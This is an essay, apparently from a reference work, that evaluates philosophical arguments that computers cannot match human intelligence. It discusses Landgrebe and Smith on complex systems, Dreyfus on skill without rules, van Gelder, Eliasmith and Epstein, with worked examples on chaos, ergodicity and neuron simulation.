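Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a stricter sense than "complicated". They contrast a complex system with a "logic system", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. A nuclear reactor is a logic system while it runs normally and becomes a complex system if it gets out of control. A system is complex if it meets any one of seven conditions: it evolves, its parts interact in ways that depend on which parts they are, several physical forces act on it together, energy flows through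 it, its behaviour depends on context, tiny differences in it grow chaotically, or it is "non-ergodic" (explained below). On their account, every organism is a complex system, while every computer program is a logic system, even one with billions of parameters.

They take their definition of intelligence from the philosopher Max Scheler. An animal behaves intelligently when it responds suitably, at once and without trial and error, to a situation that is new both to it and to its species. They would say a machine had general intelligence if it either matched human intelligence or coped with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. The second condition is about performance, so their conclusion rules out human-level performance as well as a humanlike inner nature.

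The brain is plausibly a complex system in this sense, and Rapaport grants it for the sake of argument. The dispute is over premises 3 and 4. Premise 4 depends heavily on how good the model has to be. Landgrebe and Smith ask for models that are "adequate and synoptic". Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, takes this to mean that the models' predictions are accurate enough to rely on in the context where people need them. On this reading, a model could be adequate for one purpose but not for another.

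### Why past data might not help

A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. A player repeatedly bets all her money on a coin toss. Heads multiplies it by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a player who starts with $100 and gets one head and one tail has $90, whichever comes first. Over many rounds, almost every player's money shrinks by about 5% a round, while a few very lucky players pull up the average. A player who knew only the crowd's average would expect to gain money over many rounds, when she would probably lose most of it.

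Landgrebe and Smith also call complex systems non-Markovian, meaning that their behaviour depends on more than the last step or two. Snakes and ladders is Markovian, because a player's chances on the next throw depend only on her current square. Conversation is non-Markovian, because a remark at dinner may make sense only to someone who remembers a quarrel from years ago.

They apply this to machine learning as follows. A learning program adjusts itself until it makes few errors on a set of past examples. Statistical theory gives reason to expect that it will also do well on new examples if they come from the same distribution as the old ones. But human life keeps changing, so the new examples come from a different distribution, and low error on the old ones doesn't guarantee low error on the new ones.

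Landgrebe and Smith are right that the guarantee disappears, but a program without a guarantee may still succeed. A woman who moves from a village to a foreign city has no guarantee that her habits will serve her there, yet she usually manages. The coin game also shows that non-ergodicity alone does not prevent modelling, since a program of a few lines can play it with exactly the right odds. Landgrebe and Smith say that such a simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. That may be true, but then something besides non-ergodicity must make those systems impossible to model. Dependence on the distant past is not enough either, because a program can keep a record of the past and consult it.

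### Large language models

According to the publisher's description, the second edition of Landgrebe and Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* shows that its arguments "apply already" to large language models, programs such as ChatGPT that learn from enormous amounts of text how to continue a passage. Landgrebe and Smith regard such a model as a very long equation that captures the regular patterns in its training text, including mostly correct syntax. They accept that this makes it a partial model of a complex system. They still class it as narrow AI, despite its range of subjects, because they think it can respond only to what its training material covers. They expect that tests built from constantly renewed material, kept out of training by developers, will show that such programs cannot cope with novelty.

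Some defenders of neural networks reply with a theorem that a network with a single hidden layer of units can approximate any continuous function as closely as anyone likes, provided the inputs stay within a bounded range. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, some network can produce it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem shows only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. It also concerns a fixed function, whereas they think human situations keep shifting. Both points are correct. The theorem does not show that a network can learn to perform at human level, but it does not support the claim that none can either.

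The second edition adds material on practical intelligence, the skill that unconsciously guides most human behaviour. *Why machines will still not rule the world* maintains that no training data for it could ever exist. That is plausible for text, since people cannot put much of their physical skill into words, but less plausible for a robot that practises a movement and records what happens, because the robot produces its own data.

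They made a more specific claim about conversation in the first edition, where they wrote that it is impossible "to even begin to collect" the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any given conversation, taken as a whole. They reasoned that each reply depends on everything before it, so the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with the number of replies. If every remark allows a thousand sensible replies, four replies allow a trillion different conversations, more than the number of stars in the galaxy, and nine allow more than the number of stars in the observable universe.

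Like Penrose's point about stored answers, this rules out a network that needs an example of every conversation, but not one that generalises. There are more than 10^19 pairs of ten-digit numbers, and a child learns to add any of them from a few hundred sums. Landgrebe and Smith would say that addition follows a fixed rule and conversation does not. That is a fair reply, but people also learn to talk from a tiny sample of possible conversations, so the number of possible conversations can't be the whole reason a network would fail.

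Events could refute this claim, unlike most of what they say about complex systems. Smith has since made another such claim, predicting in a 2025 interview that no machine will ever beat people at poker if the players can see one another (quoted in Kinsella, *Barry Smith on Artificial Intelligence*). When the interviewer asked whether he was 100% certain of the book's claims, Smith replied that "you only ever achieve greatness through bravery."

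### No known mathematics and no possible mathematics

Rapaport's main objection is to premise 4. Landgrebe and Smith say that they mean impossibility in the strict sense, where mathematics itself rules out a solution. Their example is the proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given program will eventually stop. Rapaport finds no such proof about complex systems in their book. He finds two different claims, which he names the Epistemic Cannot and the Logical Cannot:

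- *Epistemic Cannot:* nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems.
- *Logical Cannot:* there cannot be any such method.

The conclusion needs the second claim, but Rapaport shows that their evidence supports the first. They write, for example, that it is impossible to model the central nervous system "using any existing form of mathematics", and that complex systems fail to meet the conditions for any "known type" of model. They concede that mathematicians will discover new types of model, but say that modelling complex systems would take a revolution that leaders in the field, such as the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, have ruled out. In the University at Buffalo's press release *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith said that the revolution would have to be greater than the invention of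 the calculus, and that he and his co-author did not expect it soon.

It is reasonable to bet against a revolution of that size in the next ten years, but the opinion of two great physicists is not a proof, and neither of them could have examined methods that did not yet exist. Rapaport also found that Landgrebe and Smith had overlooked methods that did exist. They wrote that a Turing machine can compute three types of logic. He named three more, including relevance logic, which AI researchers had studied for some forty years at the university where he and Smith both worked. The omission is minor, but it matters because their conclusion depends on having left nothing out.

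Landgrebe and Smith have answered that the limit comes from physics. They say scientists have learned from thermodynamics that non-ergodic systems with unstable sets of possible states elude mathematical modelling. They add that human mathematical ability extends only to regularities, almost certainly for biological reasons. This clarifies their position but does not strengthen it, because no law of thermodynamics is about models, and a limit in human biology would be a fact about people, which nobody can establish by mathematics alone. In their 2026 essay they honestly present their claim as a belief, writing that "we do not think" the human mind can create the mathematics required, with or without the help of learning algorithms.

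They have better support for the claim that we are unlikely to write down the equations of a human brain soon. They advised Rapaport to consult a standard neuroscience textbook, which summarises about a century of research in 1,696 pages and contains almost no mathematics. They also point out that specifying a brain at the level of quantum physics would require knowing the initial state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles and the surroundings that constantly act on them, which nobody knows how to measure.

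### Does a machine have to copy a brain?

All this matters only if premise 3 is true and a human-level machine has to contain a model of the human brain. Rapaport distinguishes simulating a person's behaviour, which means producing the same results by any method, from emulating it, which means producing them in the same way. He thinks most AI researchers want only to simulate it. He quotes a remark attributed to John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI: "I don't care about biology. I care about intelligence."

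Landgrebe and Smith define emulation as imitating the behaviour of one thing by means of another. On that definition, premise 3 is almost trivially true, since a machine that performs as people do will in some sense imitate them, but this does not mean that anyone has to model the brain. If emulation instead means reproducing how the brain works, premise 3 would require a model of the brain, but it would then need a defence. Landgrebe and Smith do say that they reject the alternatives later in the book. Rapaport objects that they reach premise 3 by treating "brain", "neurocognitive system" and "intelligence" as the same thing, when AI researchers are partly trying to find out whether intelligence needs a brain.

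They come closer to an argument in their 2026 essay, where they say that human behaviour depends on the entire system working, because even a partial disturbance of the brain, such as intoxication, impairs that behaviour. This is good evidence that a human brain needs its parts, but poor evidence that every intelligent system needs the same ones. Similarly, the fact that a petrol car stops when its fuel line breaks doesn't show that every car needs a fuel line, since electric cars run without one.

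Landgrebe and Smith used turbulence as an example of something nobody can fully model, and Rapaport asked what it has to do with cognition. They replied that turbulent blood flow keeps neurons working and that electrical activity spreads through the brain much as turbulence does. But a computer does not depend on blood flow, and they would have to show that the electrical patterns do something for thought that nothing else could do.

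Engineers also build things they cannot fully model. Rapaport notes that Landgrebe and Smith's examples of systems that cannot be completely analysed include steam engines and computers. In replying to other critics, Landgrebe and Smith conceded that no mathematical model covers how car and aeroplane tyres slow down through friction, and that engineers may rely on tests that are not mathematical. Developers of neural networks similarly train a system, test it and change it, usually without equations that explain why it works. So they might not need a predictive theory of intelligence to build a human-level machine either, though the machine would still have to pass the tests.

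Rapaport also objects that Landgrebe and Smith demand perfection. They require self-driving cars, for example, to have the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, which no human driver has ever had. They count it as a failure when a program misses a pun or answers an urgent cry for help with a routine question, but people under pressure do both. Rapaport adds that a model must leave things out to be useful. An animal that attended to everything around it would be too overwhelmed to act.

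Landgrebe and Smith counted 33 uses of "perfection" and its variants in Rapaport's essay, but they deny that perfection plays any role in their own argument. They argue that mathematics cannot model any complex system, even the one that lets a foraging parrot master a new situation on the first attempt. They add that nobody knows how to emulate such a system "at any level of exactness".

This is hard to reconcile with their other statements. They call language models partial models of a complex system. *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) compares a machine's partial emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, which partially emulates the weather. Weather forecasts are inexact but very useful. They could more defensibly claim that any partial model will leave out whatever lets people and parrots handle new situations. That could be true, but it does not follow from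 the model being partial. To support it, one would have to identify the missing ability and show that no program can have it.

### Small errors that grow

Their best point is the closest they come to a mathematical reason why an approximate model must fail. They write that the results of even an approximate model of a complex system will "deviate exponentially from reality". Rapaport took them to be suggesting that a complete model belongs to the class of problems called NP, some of which seem to need exponentially growing computing time. This looks like a misreading, because they are talking about errors, which can grow exponentially even in a calculation that runs quickly.

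A simple rule shows how. Take a number x between 0 and 1, multiply it by 1 − x, multiply the result by 4, and repeat. Here are two sequences that start almost together:

| Step | Starting at 0.300 | Starting at 0.301 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.842 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.533 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 |

After eight steps the second sequence is useless as a prediction of the first. Measuring the starting number more precisely postpones the failure by only a few steps, because the error roughly doubles with each step. If a brain behaves at all like this, no scan, however good, will let anyone predict a particular person's thoughts far into the future. That is a serious objection to the hope of "uploading" someone, if the copy is supposed to live exactly the life the original would have lived.

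The objection is much weaker against a machine that performs at human level. The second sequence stops matching the first, but it stays between 0 and 1 and, in the long run, moves around that range in the same way. A weather model run for a simulated year will get the date of nearly every storm wrong and still produce realistic storms. Similarly, Rapaport argues that there is no generic brain to copy and that human intelligence covers a range, so a machine only has to get within that range. Two equally good doctors would not say the same words to the same patient, and even one doctor might not repeat herself if she could live the same morning twice with a few molecules displaced.

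Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the sequences in the table have stable long-run statistics and human life doesn't, so a machine has no fixed range to stay within. This is partly right, since what counts as a sensible remark in 2026 is different from what counted as one in 1950. But a machine in conversation does not have to forecast the whole exchange from its opening words. It responds to what the other person says as the conversation goes on, just as forecasters feed new observations into their models every day. Errors compound fastest when nothing corrects them. A program that works alone for days may compound its errors, as people do, but how badly it does so is an empirical question.

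Landgrebe and Smith also argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would not help, because it would reproduce only one path through an unpredictable world and could not predict that world. But a person also follows only one path through the world and cannot predict it. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. An exact simulation of such a brain, connected to the same world, would have the same ability, and being unable to predict the world would handicap it no more than it handicaps a person.

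Simon raises a related difficulty for an argument he attributes to Landgrebe and Smith, that people cope with complex surroundings, that a computer could cope only by modelling them adequately, and that no such model is possible. He objects that "cope" has two meanings here. People don't cope if coping means doing as well as someone with adequate models would, and a computer might cope without such models if it means anything less demanding. Landgrebe and Smith agreed that the argument was flawed but said it was Simon's, not theirs. They still have to explain why a machine needs a kind of model that people do without.

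### Uses that no list could contain

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, reach a similar conclusion from biology. They start from affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings offer to a creature with goals, such as a step it can climb or a locked door that keeps it out. They argue that general intelligence includes the ability to find new affordances. For example, someone with a leaking ceiling may plug the hole with a cork wrapped in a waxed rag and hold it there with duct tape, although nobody designed these things for that purpose.

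Their central example is an engine block, which drives a car but can also serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight or a wine rack, and has corners sharp enough to crack coconuts. They argue that nobody could list all such uses in advance, and that nobody can deduce one use from another, because the features that make the block a good paperweight do not include the sharp corners that break a coconut. An algorithm, they say, can only draw out the consequences of the categories its designers gave it, its "ontology". It can combine these categories in vast numbers of ways, like Lego bricks, but it can't make new ones, as a child can with a cutter and sticky tape. They conclude that no Turing machine can have true general intelligence.

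Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, had already argued that set theory cannot capture affordances. Even if that is right, a program can find a use without having a list of uses. A short program can print the whole numbers one after another without containing a list of them. Another could print every possible string of English letters, eventually including a description of every use of an engine block that anyone will ever put into English. That program would be worthless, because it could not separate the good ideas from the nonsense. The difficulty is therefore in picking out what is relevant, and has little to do with the length of the list.

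Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues later take up this difficulty in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024). They argue that an organism has to decide what matters in a situation before it can apply any method to it. An algorithm for deciding this would need a well-defined set of options to search, but choosing those options would require another search for what is relevant, and so on without end. They infer that organisms do not find what is relevant by computation.

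The regress shows that no system can calculate in advance what to consider at every level. The process has to start from something that was not chosen by such a calculation. Evolution gives animals this starting point through senses that respond to some things and not others. A program can start with tendencies that came from its designers or its training, and revise them when they lead to failure. Jaeger and colleagues compare finding relevance to natural selection, in which strategies compete in the world and the better ones survive. They deny that an algorithm can fully capture this process in a living thing, but the regress alone does not show that they are right.

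Roli and colleagues consider a robot that has to open a coconut using only an engine block. They argue that the robot might discover, by moving at random, that the block is hard and sharp. But it could not know that this discovery brings it closer to its goal and that pushing the block to the left does not, so it would succeed only by luck. They accept that the robot could work out the answer if it already knew that the block has hard corners, that hard corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable, but they would not count this as discovering anything new. By that standard, people rarely discover anything new either, because a person who cracks a coconut on an engine block has usually been breaking things on hard edges since childhood.

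Roli and colleagues also reply to the objection that learning programs find patterns nobody told them about. They say the program still never sets its own goals, because designers choose the data and the measure of success. They trace the ability to set goals to the way organisms continually build and repair themselves, and argue that staying alive matters to an organism, while nothing matters to an algorithm. They also deny that an algorithm's actions can arise from the "historicity" of its internal organisation. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, objects that "historicity" is an obscure word for memory, and that language models have memory in the billions of values they learn in training. That answers the point about history, but memory alone does not make a program an organism that maintains itself.

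The argument about goals is stronger if general intelligence means having purposes of one's own. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, includes setting one's own goals in the definition and judges true general intelligence "extremely unlikely" within the current algorithmic approach. If anyone ever creates it, he expects it to come from a biological laboratory. He also accepts that algorithms may outdo people at specific cognitive tasks. Performing at human level is different from having purposes of one's own. An engineer who repairs a bridge because the city asked her to is pursuing a goal someone else set, and she still needs all her ingenuity to do it.

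Roli and colleagues compare their conclusion to Gödel's theorem. They say that any formal model will miss some behaviour of organisms, and that people can extend the model to include it, but the process never finishes. No human being can do everything organisms can do either, so a machine could fall permanently short of that and still perform as well as a person. They grant that if nobody could tell a sophisticated algorithm from a true agent by observing it, their argument might have no practical importance. They answer that their account of agency explains more about living things than an algorithmic account does. That may well be true, but it does not limit what a machine can do.

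## The view that brains and computers work too differently

Landgrebe and Smith hold that nobody could model a brain well enough to build a machine that matches it. Other critics argue from how brains work. They variously claim that skill belongs to a living body, that thought is continuous while a computer moves in steps, that brains store nothing like a file, or that minds deal with the world from moment to moment while a Turing machine runs in isolation on its tape.

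All of this could be true without limiting what machines can do. A brain may have no tape or table of rules, and so not be organised like a Turing machine, but a program might still work out its behaviour. That would be impossible by any method only if the brain did something a Turing machine cannot compute, which is a far stronger claim. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) illustrates the difference with the planets, which do not solve equations as they travel round the sun, although people have found equations that describe their motion. A computer can calculate where Mars will be next year even though the solar system is not organised like a computer.

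### Skill without rules

In the early 1960s, Dreyfus taught philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Students told Dreyfus that computers had made his courses on knowledge and perception obsolete, Brey (2001) recounts in *Hubert Dreyfus*. Most AI programs of the time applied explicit rules to symbols that stood for facts. Dreyfus attacked the assumption behind these programs, that anything people do in an orderly way can be written down as rules and that a computer could do it by following them.

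One of Dreyfus's examples is riding a bicycle. A rider who keeps her balance steers along a series of curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of her speed. That rule describes what she achieves, but she has never heard of it, and it does not explain how she stays up. People learning to drive or dance do begin by following rules, slowly and awkwardly. Dreyfus argued that they later hand control over to the body, and that their new smoothness and flexibility suggest they are not just following the old rules unconsciously.

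He relied on phenomenology, a philosophical tradition that describes experience from the first-person view. Someone who reaches for water and gets a mouthful of milk at first tastes neither. Once she recognises the milk, she can tell whether it is fresh or sour. He concluded that people first grasp a whole, guided by only partly definite bodily expectations, and that the whole gives the details their meaning. He thought a digital computer has to start from definite details and build up to the whole.

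It is also hard to say when a rule applies. Brey illustrates this with the word "hot". A program might have one rule that hot things have a high temperature and another that they have a sharp, peppery taste. It then needs a third rule for choosing between them, such as applying the second when the text is about spicy food. But a text about spicy food can also describe a dish straight from the oven, so the third rule needs exceptions, and more rules for when those exceptions apply.

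Facts cause the same trouble. Someone betting on a horse usually looks at its age, its jockey and its past results. Occasionally it matters more that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey's mother died yesterday. Nobody would have listed "grieving people work badly" as a fact about horse racing. A program that checked every fact it had would never finish, but if it ignored most of them, it might miss the one that decided the race. Dreyfus thought that people recognise what matters because they are already involved in the situation and have something at stake in it. He concluded that people, because they have bodies, can do things "beyond the capacities of any heuristically programmed robot", meaning a robot that runs on programmed rules of thumb.

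Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, had already replied to Dreyfus's earlier papers in a furious memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He objected that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none existed. For example, Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking the entries one by one. But a program can open an alphabetical list in the middle, discard the half that cannot contain the item, and repeat, which finds any of a million entries in about twenty steps. Papert was right to object to Dreyfus's reasoning, but alphabetical order does not help with the jockey, because nobody can sort facts in advance by their relevance to every future question.

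Papert also accused Dreyfus of comparing machines with imaginary people. Dreyfus had written that a program would sometimes do worse than an intelligent human if it left out possibly relevant facts. Papert replied that the same is true of anyone who is not superhumanly quick-witted and well informed. When Dreyfus reused the passage in 1972, he specified a human with the same information. That makes the comparison fairer, but two people with the same information place different bets, so an occasional bad bet would not put a machine outside the human range.

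Another of Papert's objections applies to Dreyfus's evidence about experience. A person looking at a clear blue sky sees no sign that her retina is a mosaic of separate cells. So even if Dreyfus described perfectly what skill feels like, the feeling of grasping something all at once is weak evidence about how a brain does it, and weaker still about how a machine would have to do it.

Turing had answered a related argument in 1950. He agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every circumstance, since even a traffic light might show red and green together. But he argued that people might still obey laws of behaviour, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". Dreyfus replied that laws of that kind belong to physics and chemistry. He granted that a digital computer could in principle imitate a nervous system by solving the equations for its physics and chemistry. But AI researchers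 were trying to process information about the world by logical rules, and he thought the success of physics gave no reason to expect this to work.

A neural network fits neither description. The computer running it follows rules for multiplying numbers, adding them and passing on the total. These rules are not about horses or the word "hot", and nobody derived them from the chemistry of a brain. Training adjusts the numbers until the network performs well, and its designers may be unable to say what rules the network follows, just as cyclists cannot say what rules they follow when riding. Dreyfus himself allowed, in passing, that a neural net might conceivably recognise a melody, but he did not add that an ordinary digital computer can run a neural net.

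*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), a critique of machine learning in the same philosophical tradition, grants that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, appear to have solved the mechanical problem that Dreyfus identified. A transformer represents each word as a list of numbers and scores how much one word matters to another by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. In a toy version, "hot" might be (2, 1), "curry" (3, 0) and "Tuesday" (0, 1). "Curry" then scores 6 and "Tuesday" 1, so "curry" has much more influence on how the program treats "hot". Real lists have thousands of entries, which come from training. The critique objects that such a program calculates relevance without caring about anything. If so, caring is not necessary for picking out what is relevant.

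After neural networks became a serious research programme, Brey reports, Dreyfus found their basic assumptions compatible with his own view of intelligence. He remained pessimistic because he thought a network would have to generalise from its experience as people do. Brey inferred that this would take millions of processing units instead of dozens or hundreds, and probably a humanlike body and upbringing too. Developers have since built networks with many millions of units, so size was a limit of engineering in 2001 rather than of computers in general. Whether a network would also need a body is a separate question.

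Dreyfus was right that rules describe skill poorly, and AI researchers learned from him. According to Brey, the MIT researchers Philip Agre and David Chapman explicitly drew on his work in designing programs that pursue goals without storing descriptions of those goals. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) agrees with him that no list of if-then rules could capture a butcher's feel for the knife and the bone. It adds that roboticists made their real breakthroughs when they stopped writing such rules and let robots learn by imitation and by trial and error.

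### Thinking in continuous time

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that cognition might not be computation. He compared cognition to the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. Two weighted arms hang from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and upwards, partly closing the steam valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. The speed of the engine and the angle of the arms influence each other at every moment. The governor controls the speed without measuring it, comparing it with a target or calculating a correction. Van Gelder suggested that a mind, a body and their surroundings might influence each other in the same way. If so, a theory of the mind should describe how they change together over time, as physicists describe a pendulum.

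This is a serious proposal about explanation, because timing is part of many human skills and a list of symbols in the right order leaves it out. But van Gelder's own example has two devices that do the same job in different ways. He also described a computational governor, which would measure the engine's speed, calculate a correction, adjust the valve and start again. If it did this fast enough, the engine would run just as steadily.

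Turing had considered the objection that a machine with separate states could not imitate a continuous nervous system. He accepted that the nervous system is continuous and that a small error about one nerve impulse can make a large difference to the next. He then took a simpler continuous machine, the differential analyser, which solved equations with moving parts. A digital computer could not predict exactly what a particular analyser would print if somebody asked it for the value of π. It could, however, choose at random among plausible answers:

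| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

These answers average 3.1406, and they vary like readings from a slightly imprecise instrument. An interrogator who saw only the typed answers would find it very difficult to tell which machine was which. Turing's reply shows that being continuous is not enough to prevent a digital computer from matching a device's performance. It does not establish that a computer could imitate a brain, which is vastly more complicated than an analyser.

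A computer can also follow a continuous process directly, in small steps. In one simple model of a neuron, its voltage V moves smoothly towards its input I, and it moves more slowly the closer it gets:

dV/dt = (I − V) / τ

The left side is the rate at which V changes, and the time constant τ sets how quickly the neuron responds. Suppose τ is 20 milliseconds (ms), the input is 1 throughout, and V starts at 0. The exact solution is V = 1 − e^(−t/τ), which gives 0.632 after 20 ms.

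A program can approximate this by treating the rate as constant for 1 ms, updating V, and working out a new rate. Each step then covers one twentieth of the remaining distance to 1. V is 0.05 after the first step and 0.0975 after the second. After twenty steps it is 0.642, which is slightly too high because the true rate falls during each millisecond and the program corrects it only at the end. Smaller steps reduce the error:

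| Length of step | Number of steps | V after 20 ms | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 20 | 0.642 | 0.0094 |
| 0.1 ms | 200 | 0.633 | 0.0009 |
| 0.01 ms | 2,000 | 0.632 | 0.0001 |

Cutting the time step to a tenth cuts the error to roughly a tenth. The program skips the instants between steps, which the neuron passes through, but with a small enough step it can get as close to the exact value as needed.

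A single neuron with a steady input is easy to simulate. In a large network that amplifies small differences, a digital copy would eventually drift away from the original and, like Turing's machine, could produce only the right sort of behaviour. That may be enough, because real neurons are noisy and do not respond in exactly the same way twice. A skill that a person shows reliably can therefore hardly depend on a difference in the tenth decimal place. If the noise itself is useful, a program can add random numbers.

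Smaller steps take more computing, though, and a skilled action fails if it comes too late. In *The Myth of the Turing Machine*, Eliasmith (2002) imagines two computers that both work out whether an approaching object is a friend or a foe. One takes less than a second and the other nearly ten minutes. They compute the same function, but if the object is a foe, the slower one may be destroyed before it finishes. Eliasmith concludes that knowing which functions a system could compute, given unlimited time, reveals little about its mind. He adds that a physical object fits an enormous number of Turing machine descriptions, depending on which of its changes an observer counts as steps, so finding a description that fits a brain would not reveal much either.

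Eliasmith's objection is a good one against anyone who thinks that Turing equivalence alone proves machines can match people, because a human-level machine also has to be fast enough. But a computer that recognises the foe in time is still a computer, and Eliasmith accepts that one can successfully describe the brain as a machine with separate states. He is arguing about what makes something a mind. For performance, his argument adds a speed requirement, and computers have some advantage in speed. Turing estimated that the parts of machines in 1950 already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

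Dreyfus thought that limits on processing speed might rule out simulating a brain's physics. He cited H. J. Bremermann's calculation that no system, artificial or living, can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second for each gram of its mass. Under that limit, even a computer the size of the Earth could not search through problems whose possibilities multiply exponentially. But living brains manage to think within the same limit, and simulating the simple neuron model would require far less processing than it allows. A human brain has something like 10^15 connections between neurons, and updating each of them every 0.1 ms would take about 10^19 updates a second. Real neurons are more complicated than the model, and nobody knows how much of the detail matters. A detailed simulation might be impractical on real hardware, which falls far short of Bremermann's limit, but the limit itself leaves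 room for an enormous amount of detail.

### A dollar bill from memory

In a widely read 2016 essay, "The Empty Brain", the American psychologist Robert Epstein made the more sweeping claim that brains do not store memories, process information or contain representations. He argued that psychologists believe otherwise only because they have taken a comparison between brains and computers literally.

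Epstein supported this with a classroom demonstration. He asked a student to draw a dollar bill on the board in as much detail as she could. Then he covered the drawing and asked her to draw the bill again, this time from a real one. She had seen dollar bills thousands of times, but her first drawing was crude and her second was far more detailed. Epstein reasoned that if her brain had stored a picture of the bill, she could have copied that. He thought that seeing dollar bills had changed her brain so that she could partly relive the experience, and that no neuroscientist would ever find a dollar bill stored in her brain.

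Epstein also cited research by Michael McBeath and colleagues on how baseball players catch fly balls. It suggested that a player just keeps moving so that the ball stays in a constant visual relationship with home plate and the scenery, instead of estimating the force and angle of the hit, predicting the ball's path and running to where it will land. Epstein described this method as free of computations, representations and algorithms.

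The computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit replied within days. *Yes, Your Brain Certainly Is a Computer* (Shallit, 2016) begins with an invented dialogue in which a woman hears that the Americans have built a flying machine and asks what kind of feathers it has. Told that it has none, she says it cannot fly. Shallit meant that a brain can compute without having the parts of a desktop computer. The analogy applies equally well to the claim that a machine cannot be intelligent because it lacks some part of a brain. Aeroplanes do need lift, though, so a sceptic can reply that the missing feature is more like lift than feathers, but must then explain why.

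Shallit points out that he can draw a rough dollar bill but could not draw a crystal of fletcherite, a mineral he has never seen. It seems right that something in his brain must account for the difference. Epstein agrees that experience changes the brain, so they are partly arguing about whether to call the change a representation. The student's crude drawing shows that she had no complete picture to copy from, but she must have had some information about dollar bills to draw one at all.

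Epstein's point is stronger as a warning against picturing memory as a store of files, as people often do. A person who remembers a scene fills in and leaves out many details, rather than opening a stored copy. Artificial neural networks do not store files either. As Shallit notes, a network that recognises a face has no single place where it keeps that face. The information is spread over many connections, and damage to some of them need not erase it. Epstein contrasts the brain with a filing system, but computers can run programs that do not work like one.

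A machine could also use the baseball player's method. Shallit calls it an elegant algorithm and adds that a robot would need many more algorithms to run without falling over. As Dreyfus's example of the cyclist suggests, a rule that describes what the player does may not be a rule she follows. That matters to a psychologist who wants to know what happens in her head, but an engineer needs only the description, since a robot could follow the rule whether or not the player does.

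Epstein's essay is about brains and supports no conclusion about the limits of machines. He accepted as reasonable the premise that computers can behave intelligently. He objected that psychologists had moved from "computers behave intelligently by processing information" to "everything intelligent processes information". People who use his essay against machine intelligence make a similar leap, from "brains do not process information" to "nothing that processes information can match a brain".

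Shallit goes too far in reply when he states as fact that the brain is a computer. He calls anything that stores and processes information a computer. On so broad a definition the statement is probably true, but we learn little from it about how brains work. He does offer some evidence that brains have no computing power that machines lack. People with extraordinary mental arithmetic skills have multiplied fifty-digit numbers in their heads, but he knows of none who could split an arbitrary hundred-digit number into its prime factors, and nobody had a fast program for that task either. This evidence is weak, because such people are rare and deliberate arithmetic is the kind of thinking that most resembles a computer's.

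### Interaction and concurrency

Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind …*, argue that the Turing machine is too narrow a model even of computing. A standard Turing machine has its whole input on the tape before it starts. It then works without interruption, one step at a time, and leaves its answer on the tape when it halts. This resembles a laboratory experiment in which a participant responds to unrelated pictures in a random order. But when a woman walking through a market turns her head towards a shout, sees a friend and crosses the street, what she does at each moment changes what she sees next.

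Interaction of this kind is one of seven features that they think let a system express more than a Turing machine can. The others are concurrency (several processes running at once), processes that never end, operation in real time, richer input such as a stream from a sensor, true randomness, and the system's ability to examine its own workings. They compare the Turing machine to a brick. An architect has to understand bricks, but can't learn what an arch can do by studying a single brick, and a house also needs windows and pipes. They think a theory of the mind that mentions only Turing machines would be incomplete in the same way.

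This is persuasive as advice to people who study the mind, but readers could easily mistake it for a claim that minds can do what computers cannot. Petters and Jung explicitly reject hypercomputation, and they state for each of the seven features that it does not change which functions a system can compute.

A Turing machine could take part in a conversation. Someone writes a message on its tape, and the machine works out a reply and halts. It keeps the rest of its tape, which now contains a record of the exchange, and computes its next reply from that record and the new message. Each reply is an ordinary computation. The machine can also run two processes at once by alternating between their steps. Turing also described computers with a random element, and remarked that an observer cannot normally tell whether a machine has one, since using the digits of π could produce a similar effect.

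Petters and Jung could fairly answer that the complete system is more than a Turing machine, because something outside the machine has to deliver the messages and a clock has to supply the time. But computers come with keyboards, clocks and network connections, and Petters and Jung say the kinds of computing they describe already exist. An operating system runs indefinitely, manages many processes and responds to interruptions. The difference they identify between a mathematical definition and real computers gives no reason to expect that real computers also differ from brains.

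This also limits how sceptics can use the Turing machine. Computers cannot compute anything that a Turing machine cannot, but they do have features it lacks, such as the clock in every phone.

Richer input is the only feature that some theorists claim adds computing power. They argue that a machine working with real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, could compute things no Turing machine can. Petters and Jung mention this claim without adopting it. A brain could gain power this way only if it held and used values with unlimited precision, which the noise in neurons makes very doubtful.

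### A body as a barrier or a part

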